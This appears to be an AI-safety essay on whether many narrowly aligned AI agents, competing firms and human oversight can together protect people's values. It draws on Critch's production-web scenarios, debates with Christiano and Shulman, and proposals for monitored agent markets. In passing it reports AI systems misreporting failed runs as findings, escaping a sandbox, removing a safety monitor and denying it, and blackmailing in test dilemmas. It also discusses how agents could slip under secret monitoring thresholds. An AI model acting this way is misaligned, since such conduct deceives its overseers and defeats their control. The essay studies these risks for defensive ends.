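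These rates are low, but a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a million conversations in every billion. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, even though people had judged every answer.

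Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their study is about individuals who consult a chatbot and doesn't measure how often people check or interrupt AI agents at work. It does show that a person's approval can be a poor guide to what they value on reflection.

### People who fix mistakes

AI systems still make enough mistakes to keep people involved in much skilled work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It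 then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

In a new round the following month, Hong (2026) again found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

For now, someone has to read and correct what the models produce, and that person can also notice when the work neglects something people value. This may not last. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. But a model can meet an employer's standard without knowing what matters to anyone outside the firm. Once models stop making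 mistakes that need correcting, the firm may no longer have a reason to keep the person who would have noticed the neglected value.

### Whose values do the coordinators bring?

The people who set and check the freight system's tasks mostly work for hauliers and shops. They know people need sleep, but they may live on quiet streets, and their employers may reward them for fast deliveries. If the people who coordinate the city's systems all come from similar backgrounds, they may also share value gaps. A thousand reviewers with the same experience could all overlook the same harm, as could a thousand copies of one model.

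Giving people control also tempts them to misuse it. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on task-directed AGI describes this moral hazard as a disadvantage of the task-based approach. A task-limited AI tempts its users for as long as they can give it orders, whereas a sovereign AI mainly tempts its builders, who have to decide what it will value before it has given them any special power. A mayor with a very capable persuasion system might use it first to encourage vaccination and later to win an election.

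Yudkowsky had a single very powerful system in mind. When thousands of people each control a limited system, none of them gains as much power, and they can check one another. But some positions carry more power than others. An official who decides which complaints the city's systems escalate could hide every complaint about their own department. Automation also weakens a check that Kulveit and colleagues consider important, the need for other people's cooperation. A mayor who wanted to harass opponents used to need clerks and police officers to help, and any of them could refuse or talk to a newspaper. If AI systems do that work and follow orders reliably, the mayor needs far fewer willing people.

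A system that could itself object to such orders could restore some of this protection, but it would need more information about values than its job requires. The alternative is to give more people a say. In Drexler's medical example, citizens' groups and legislatures oversee the research alongside the organizations that pay for it. The city could let residents suspend a night route until the council had heard their case. The family beside the ring road could then raise a value that nobody at the freight company had considered, provided they knew which system was sending the lorries.

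## Would competition stop well-aligned systems from serving people?

A haulier can suspend a night route for the sake of residents only if someone at the company can still slow the freight system down. But a company that pauses to consult people may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition might therefore push people out of the decisions even if every AI system has one-to-one alignment, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its own user or owner wants.

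### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which competition between firms leads to human extinction. It begins when software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff and even settle conflicts. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry.

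The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, become able to run without input from outside the group. Critch calls this network a production web. One member develops an assistant that can do engineering, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.

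Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can bring a legal case for harm to consumers. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. Each firm roughly maximizes production, but its objective is a mass of parameters that developers tuned for good business results. Board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

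*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a later version in which the firms have learned a mixture of goals, such as profit, market share and social status, by imitating human business leaders. People can still stop the web by force, but even the best case brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to reach the same outcome even if something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters which agents carry out which steps.

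His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted one catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

In the production web, competition eliminates slower producers, so the process keeps moving toward the same outcome whichever jobs producers automate first. The process resembles Flint's optimizing systems, and Critch advises against treating it as an agent. He recommends giving each agent strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them. Such a process can also be good for people. Critch's example is a market in which suppliers of regulation compete to offer better rules.

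If the story is right, it supports the composition argument's fourth premise, because competition removes the people who could have supplied the missing values. A reader who admired the post objected that it assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

### Would an aligned firm abandon its owners?

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the discussion beneath the post. An aligned firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as it could, but it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why firms produce and reinvest so much, but not why their owners would stop benefiting. If oxygen ran short, an aligned firm should work as hard to secure it for its owners as it does to secure electricity for its factories. It should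 also warn its board of the danger and ask for help.

Critch replies that by then the board has stopped holding such conversations. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that its members can correct it. These check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to manage without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping the check-ins, but the boards fail to agree, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

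Christiano considers a system plainly misaligned if it keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when someone can check. He regards both as central examples of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks competition can weaken it through many small concessions, each of which a board accepts.

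Christiano and Critch partly disagree about the meaning of a word, but Christiano's objection also exposes a gap in the story. A capable deputy who stops meeting her employer will make some choices the employer would have corrected, but she won't use up the employer's drinking water, because she already knows the employer wants to live. Fewer check-ins can explain why a firm gradually serves its owners less well, but a firm that knowingly lets its owners die must have had a serious fault from the start. Critch agreed in the discussion that the story would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate.

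The objection is less reassuring for people who don't own the firms, because alignment with the owners doesn't protect anyone else. Critch quotes an example from Katja Grace in which a man called Bob gets a great business and an AI system gets the future. Both prefer this, but everyone else is worse off.

### Bargains over output and over people

Critch also expects AI systems to be better at agreeing on simple aims, such as higher output, than on complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. A steelmaker and a power company can quickly agree to charge each other less. To agree to leave people in control, they would have to define control and find a way to check each other's compliance.

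He imagines two cultures with advanced AI, both of which want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence, too gradually to prompt the leaders of either culture to discuss it. That culture becomes more productive and threatens to dominate the other, which then encourages a similar group of its own. Because the two groups have similar aims, they cooperate easily, and together they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

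Christiano asks why this would happen. If American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money, and competition would eliminate companies that did this. The companies therefore face the same obstacles to cooperation as the two countries do. Critch answers that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both would gain.

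They could, but such a deal also benefits their owners. Like the earlier bargains between the freight and power systems, it endangers whatever neither party values. Critch's point therefore applies more strongly to the families along a freight route, or to a value nobody can measure, than to the shareholders in his story.

### What it costs to serve people

Christiano doubts the story mainly because serving people costs very little. A firm that pays for its owners' food, safety and comfort has less to reinvest, so it grows more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything. He supposes that the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, that owner's share of the world has fallen by about half.

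In the simplest growth model the loss is smaller. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. An owner who saves a fraction *s* while the average is *a* therefore keeps the following proportion of their original share after the economy has grown by a factor *G*:

*G*<sup>*s*/*a* − 1</sup> = 10,000<sup>0.95/0.99 − 1</sup> ≈ 0.69.

The owner still has about 69% of the original share and is almost 6,900 times richer. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. This strengthens Christiano's case, because the owner loses less than a third of their share even while spending five times the fraction of each year's income that the average saver does.

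However, the model assumes that people who consult their firms earn the same return as people who don't. Critch agrees that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worries about the early period, when firms that ignore human values may grow faster than the rest. The table shows what happens to the same owner if check-ins also lower the return on investment.

| Owner's return compared with the average | Part of the original share that remains |
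|---|---|
| The same | 69% |
| 1% lower | 63% |
| 10% lower | 28% |
| 50% lower | 0.8% |

Spending on people therefore matters much less than a lasting reduction in growth. If check-ins reduce returns by 1%, Christiano is right that competition works too slowly to matter, but if they reduce returns by half, almost all wealth ends up with people who have stopped using check-ins.

The model also leaves out land, clean water and other things that don't grow with the economy. An owner who is 6,900 times richer could still lose an auction for farmland to someone who is 10,000 times richer. People who own nothing start with a share of zero and stay at zero. Christiano points out that taxes usually transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars redistribute wealth even faster.

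Christiano cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that the competitive disadvantage stays small even over cosmic timescales. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilizations colonizing the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand nearly as fast if they wait to spend resources on happiness until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. They should therefore be almost as competitive as the Locusts.

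This works for values that can be satisfied later. People on Earth can't put off eating and breathing until the competition is over, and parents can't postpone their children's childhoods. The Locusts might also gain speed by burning resources that the Eudaimonians want to save, in which case copying the Locusts would destroy some of what the Eudaimonians were competing for.

### Could governments stop it?

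Shulman argued in the 2021 discussion that a few governments could stop the production web. He put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies, have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about such a danger would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, would probably die. The governments are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to accept a large loss of efficiency while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

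Critch put the probability of a catastrophic race this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology, and the safety of what it does, until humanity died out against its will. He put the probability of a single power taking over the world at most at about 3%. These were personal estimates from 2021. He would have given higher ones three years earlier, but computer scientists had since begun to discuss the risks and governments had begun to press for regulation.

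Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it much harder to see how competition between company boards could kill everyone without an extreme failure of one-to-one alignment. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it leads people to give misaligned systems too much freedom. He also acknowledged that governments might lose their ability to intervene if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers.

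His argument works best against a danger that leaders can recognize. Critch's story of the two cultures describes a change too gradual to cause alarm, though an aligned adviser should be able to notice a slow trend and report where it leads. *TASRA* suggests how governments could look for such trends, using the US Food and Drug Administration as a model because it protects people from amounts of lead too small to notice in a single meal. Companies would report how they use large amounts of computing power, much as they already report their use of money. One or more institutions would also monitor how AI systems interact worldwide, since audits of individual companies could miss harm that arises from interactions between companies.

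### Fast decisions and slow ones

Drexler argues that competition gives companies and governments a reason to hand some decisions to AI systems but not others. Computers can make what Drexler calls tactical decisions, such as how to guide a defensive missile or trade shares, faster than any person, so anyone who insists on making them personally will lose. Strategic decisions guide what people do over months or years, and their quality matters more than their speed. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

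A leader in a hurry can scan the list and make a quick, gut decision. A strategy can also provide for immediate action. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it allows for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Unless leaders are confident that AI systems will always choose as people would wish, handing them increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. Drexler therefore expects leaders to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

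Critch's boards keep their formal authority and decide for themselves to go faster. They hand over many quick decisions to AI systems, but together these can amount to a strategy. Suppose a trucking company's board meets every three months, while its AI system signs delivery contracts every hour. By the next meeting, the company may have promised forty night deliveries a day for the next five years. The board can still cancel the contracts, but the penalties might bankrupt the company.

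The board would do better to limit the length of contracts in advance and review their combined effect at each meeting. The system could keep working during the review, so the company would lose very little. It would lose far more if the board had to approve every contract. One participant in the 2021 discussion guessed that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-ins in mind. Christiano may expect it to take more and more work to keep a misaligned system on course as it becomes more capable. Critch may expect check-ins to remain easy for a small team but to become too slow for a competitive company.

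Drexler's argument therefore answers Critch only if occasional reviews are enough. They might be enough for a system that understands its owners and reports problems itself, but this is less likely if people have to find the system's mistakes, because reviewers can check so little of its work.

Another of Critch's stories shows how people can choose a strategy and still lose control. Two hostile countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people read the warnings, but they have public orders to retaliate, so the result is the same. Both versions fit Drexler's description of a strategy that people choose slowly and carry out fast, when the leaders needed one that left someone time to doubt the warning.

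### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers face the pressure that Critch describes, and some have given way to it. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of more capable models, under competitive pressure in February 2026. That September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed views much like those of one of Critch's board members. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" could increase the risks of AI and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly.

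But one developer had already slowed down on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. The pause was temporary, so it doesn't settle how long a company could hold back alone.

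Governments have also intervened, as Shulman predicted they could. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to test its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. In each case, officials had to deal with one company and a danger they already recognized, whereas the production web involves thousands of companies whose products are so cheap and useful that the danger is hard to see.

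By the end of November, developers were openly seeking the kind of bargain that Critch's boards fail to make. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though it also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

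Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Rivals are less likely to accept an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage, though Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

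These events are only a partial test of Critch's story, because a model that escapes from its sandbox is not doing what its developer wants. They fit Shulman's view that competition is most dangerous when people don't yet have one-to-one alignment. They also fit Drexler's prediction, since people made the decisions to pause training and restrict access. But the decisions that boards hand over in Critch's story are smaller and far more numerous, and a company could hand them over without announcing it.

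## What would the whole need if not complete values?

Even if the composition argument's four premises are all true today, the composite may not need values as complete as a sovereign AI's, because people might be able to supply the missing values later.

A sovereign AI needs complete values from the start because people may never get a chance to correct them. It doesn't wait for orders, so nobody has a regular occasion to change its values. It also has a reason to resist correction, since it would do less for its current goals if people replaced them. If its makers forget about sleep, and its procedure for learning values doesn't reveal the omission, people may sleep badly for as long as it runs.

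Orders to task-limited systems expire, and a missing value can enter with the next one. The total loss from an omission is roughly

*L* = *ℓT* + *P*,

where *ℓ* is the loss per day, *T* is the number of days until someone changes course, and *P* is whatever loss continues after that. If nobody can correct a sovereign, *T* has no limit, so even a small daily loss becomes enormous. The composite can afford many omissions as long as *T* is short and *P* is small. It needs a sovereign's completeness only where its effects are irreversible, which makes *P* large, or where people can no longer change course.

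### Lorries and a wood

In the earlier freight example, leaving sleep out of the specification cost the city $20 a night. If residents complain and the council introduces a fee after 90 nights, the omission has cost $1,800. Although the families can't recover the sleep they lost, the fee stops the loss from growing.

Suppose the planning system proposes clearing a 300-year-old wood for a freight depot, and no specification mentions the wood. Complaints after 90 days would be useless because a replacement would take 300 years to grow, so the wood's value has to be considered before the decision.

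But nobody has to know the value in advance. Say the depot is worth 10 points to the city. There is an 80% chance that residents value the wood at 2 points and a 20% chance that they value it at 30, which averages 7.6. Clearing the wood now gains 2.4 points on average. Suppose the council instead loses 1 point by waiting to find out what residents think, and clears the wood only if they value it at 2. It then has an 80% chance of gaining 8 points, which averages 5.4 after subtracting the point lost to the delay. Waiting is better, even though the council's best guess favours the depot.

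The planning system can therefore make the right choice without knowing what the wood is worth. It has to recognize that nobody could restore the wood, that residents might value it highly, and that they could say so if asked. This still takes some knowledge of values, because almost every act has permanent effects and the system has to judge which ones people might care about. Burning diesel in a lorry is irreversible, for example, but a system that asked permission for every litre could not make its deliveries.

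Sometimes nobody can tell in advance that an act will do permanent harm. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimize a protein interaction. The work looks harmless, but if a new pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later emerges, the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. A pause before publication would help only if someone knew what to look for.

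People can also lose the ability to change course through a series of steps, each of which they could have undone. If a haulier replaces one driver with software, it can later hire a new driver. Once every haulier has replaced all its drivers and the last driving school has closed, the council can't stop the freight system without emptying the shops. A rule that applies only to irreversible decisions wouldn't cover this, because no single decision was irreversible.

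People might also keep the ability to change course but no longer want to. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", meaning that AI systems change the values people use to judge them. Children who grow up beside the night route may not expect quiet, and a council that surveyed them might conclude that nothing was wrong. But people's values have always changed with their circumstances, often for the better, so preserving today's values for ever would also take away the ability to change course.

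### Four ways to manage without completeness

Several arrangements could keep *T* short and *P* small. They differ in how much knowledge of values they require and in who or what must have it.

| Arrangement | Value knowledge it needs | Where the knowledge sits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad values in narrow jobs | A rough grasp of most things people care about | In the general model behind each system | Users override it, or every copy has the same gap |
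| Constraints passed to subtasks | The limits that apply to the whole job | In the order for each subtask | Nobody wrote the limit down |
| Rules in the agents' market | Which harms to charge for, and how much risk to allow | In fees, standards and laws | Agents evade the rules, or someone takes control of them |
| Power to halt and revise | Which permanent effects might matter to people | Mostly with people, who judge the results | People notice too late or can't afford to stop |

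### Broad values in narrow jobs

A system can contain broad information about what people value even if its specification is narrow. A haulier today might well build its freight system on a general language model, which already contains the information that lorries wake people. That information may or may not affect what the system does.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, argues that models must understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version, models should be faithful to human intent, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with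 care. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. A freight system that followed these principles would have a reason to consider the families on its route, even if its order mentioned only time and fuel.

This would not turn the freight system into a sovereign. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that explains why. A model that takes instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. A model should instead point out what users may have overlooked and let them decide.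 The freight system would tell the haulier that forty lorries a night will wake the street's residents, and leave the decision to the haulier.

The haulier might decide to send them anyway. Mowshowitz notes that users can override the new Spec's instruction to control side effects, which only OpenAI's own rules could do under the previous version, though the change may make little practical difference. The families are not users, so they depend on the remaining limits, such as the rule against breaking the law. The models also do not always follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits this, and that a week earlier it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

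Broad values also have to carry over to jobs that are very different from the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

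They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Both results suggest that a model can learn values in one setting and apply them in a very different one, as a model with a narrow job and broad values would need to do.

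Almost anyone would recognize the wrongs in the dilemmas, but lost sleep along a freight route is easy to overlook. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and a haulier may well give its system another name. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to the earlier safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations and so prepared the models poorly for work as agents.

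Relying on a few general models also makes their developers' choices very influential. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different specs. If a spec neglects something, every freight, rent and hiring system built on the model may neglect it too, and this shared gap could be harder to spot than five separate ones. Values that a model does hold can also get lost when copies of it divide up a job, as happened in the experiments with teams of Claude agents.

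### Constraints passed to subtasks

A more direct way to protect a value is to attach it to the work. If the council forbids night lorries outside the hospital, the order could carry this rule to every agent that does part of the job. An agent could add constraints when delegating but never remove any.

It matters that software does the copying. If each agent had to pass the rule on itself and did so 95% of the time, the rule would survive five handovers only 77% of the time and ten handovers 60%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing such constraints into smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The contract for a subtask would set out the payment, the computing power the agent may use, the data it must not touch and the principles it must follow. If the result broke any of these terms, the contract would withhold payment and alert an overseer.

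A program can check how much computing power an agent used, but not whether a timetable is considerate. Tomašev and colleagues would give such questions to an "AI judge", which checks the result against the constraints and passes or fails it. The judge should come from an independent body, because agents may try to manipulate it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation that promotes its own token, also proposes keeping rule-writing, execution and judging separate. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec addresses the problem through the models themselves, which must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden part.

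Giving each agent a copy of a constraint doesn't always preserve it. "No lorries outside the hospital" works as well for ten agents as for one. But if ten agents each receive the rule "at most three lorries a night on this street", thirty lorries may turn up. Someone has to divide the three lorries among the agents or keep a shared count. Limits on totals therefore need a record of the whole job, which no agent with a single subtask has.

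The agents need to know little about values under this arrangement, but whoever writes the order has to think of everything that matters. It would have helped the software teams that stopped considering misinformation, because their original instructions mentioned it, but it would not help the families beside the ring road if the council never thought about sleep.

### Rules in the agents' market

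Contracts protect only what someone writes into each order. Tomašev and colleagues also want to build safety into the market where agents find and pay one another. Their design has four layers, so one layer can catch what another misses.

*Market design* sets the rules of trade. The market runs in a sandbox separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and everything that enters or leaves passes through a monitored gate. Each agent has an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and a permanent record shows who decided what. Agents can use only the data and tools their registered role requires. Before taking on a risky job, an agent deposits a stake, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

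This layer also charges agents for some harms. If an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge for each entry based on how closely it resembles existing ones, so an agent whose data were 95% redundant would pay a high fee. Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, such as a surge in transactions. They might slow down a few agents at first, and in an emergency they would pause all nonessential activity.

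*Baseline agent safety* sets conditions for entry. An agent has to resist manipulation, stop when an authorized person tells it to, work inside its own sandbox and keep records that auditors can follow. It also has to be aligned individually. Tomašev and colleagues expect existing alignment methods to need changes, because developers designed them for agents that deal with people rather than with one another.

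*Monitoring and oversight* looks for problems the rules did not anticipate. Software tracks transactions and computing power as they move through the market, and trained people from several independent bodies can investigate and intervene. Testers attack groups of agents as well as single ones. Some warning thresholds have to stay secret, because an agent that knew them could keep its activity just below them.

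*Regulation* comes from outside the market. The law could hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, as it does a company, so that injured people would not have to work out which agent was at fault. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Other rules would stop any group from accumulating too much power, and international agreements would keep countries from harboring unsafe agents.

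Tomašev and colleagues argue that the design would be robust if its layers fail for largely different reasons. That is plausible for technical faults, but a value gap affects every layer. If nobody has thought about sleep, there will be no fee for disturbing it, no law against disturbing it, and no test or indicator for it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but each channel for doing so is also a possible escape route. Agents could produce more requests than people can verify. Careful agents may cost more and lose business to careless ones, although safety certificates might let them charge higher prices. Someone also has to run the central parts of the system, and anyone who captured those parts could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Many of the measures don't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues still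 think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one AI.

### The power to halt and revise

All three arrangements need someone to think of a value before a system neglects it. People who can halt and revise the systems can act on values that nobody had thought of in advance. To keep that power, they need to limit acts that would destroy it.

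Limiting only irreversible acts could also make human review practical, because most of a busy system's decisions are easy to reverse. If only one in 100,000 of the freight system's 31.5 million decisions a year has serious permanent effects, a single full-time reviewer could spend more than six hours on each of them, but finding them would be difficult.

One way to find them is to ask what an act would prevent people from doing later. Großmann cites Krakovna and colleagues (2020), who propose that an agent should preserve the ability to do future tasks. An agent that might later be told to lead a school trip through the wood would have a reason not to cut it down, even without knowing why anyone would want such a trip. But the depot would make other tasks possible, such as loading fifty lorries at once, so someone still has to decide which future tasks count. Großmann accepts that the method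 can reduce side effects in controlled settings but considers it much harder to apply in an open society.

Stopping a system is also harder once it has delegated work. If the council halts the freight system, the agents it hired to buy fuel and book depots may carry on. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every process that an agent starts or passes to others, and to have a safe way to resume work if the halt turns out to be a mistake. Developers have built part of this for their own use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A freight system that made one decision a second could make up to 35 more before it stopped. Lorries already on the road would still need somewhere to go, and one might be due at a hospital.

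The systems themselves shouldn't interfere with human oversight. Mowshowitz says the new Model Spec requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report evidence that oversight has failed. A system can do this with very little knowledge of other values.

People also need to find out when something is wrong. Großmann points out that AI agents can flood public consultations with comments, much as they can flood employers with job applications. A council that once received fifty complaints about night lorries might receive fifty thousand on all sorts of subjects. Each agent would be doing what its user asked, but together they could make it hard for the council to find the complaint that mattered. Großmann suggests that developers and the affected institutions should work together to fix such problems as soon as they appear.

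### Alignment at each level of organization

The flood of complaints illustrates Großmann's main argument, from November 2026, that people have to re-establish alignment at every level of organization. If individual models are safe to use because they are aligned, their alignment has to hold when they interact with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate test, the members' alignment did not guarantee the group's. The same problem returns when the group deals with people, institutions and changing incentives. In the city, people would have to check the freight system, then the company that runs it, then all five systems together, and finally the effects on residents.

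Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies that people and institutions will moderate its effects. Großmann agrees, but argues that institutions also adapt to AI and can create new risks in doing so. Another objection is that alignment is only supposed to prevent catastrophes. Großmann replies that people can't always recognize catastrophes in advance, because a small change may push something past a threshold. Suppose a small group of hackers would give up on a target because it runs unfamiliar software. An AI that explains the software and interprets some logs has done nothing forbidden, but the attack may now succeed.

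Another objection is that approximate alignment is good enough. Großmann replies that rare failures accumulate when millions of people use a system, and that copying and competition can spread them. This reply is strong when the failures are permanent, but how good the alignment has to be depends on which failures people can repair. If they can repair them, the damage may level off, as it did in the earlier calculation where people restored 1% of the lost value after each step.

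Großmann also argues mainly that aligning individual systems doesn't guarantee an aligned group. Alignment might still carry over often, and the earlier result about non-interference suggests that good design can help.

Checking every level doesn't require complete values at every level either. A check on one lorry can cover its speed and noise, and a check on the company can cover how many lorries use the same street. Only a check on the whole city would show that new flats stand beside the night route. Each check needs to cover only the effects that first appear at its level, and the level above can correct some of its mistakes. Society as a whole has nobody outside it to step in, so people have to keep the ability to correct its mistakes from within.
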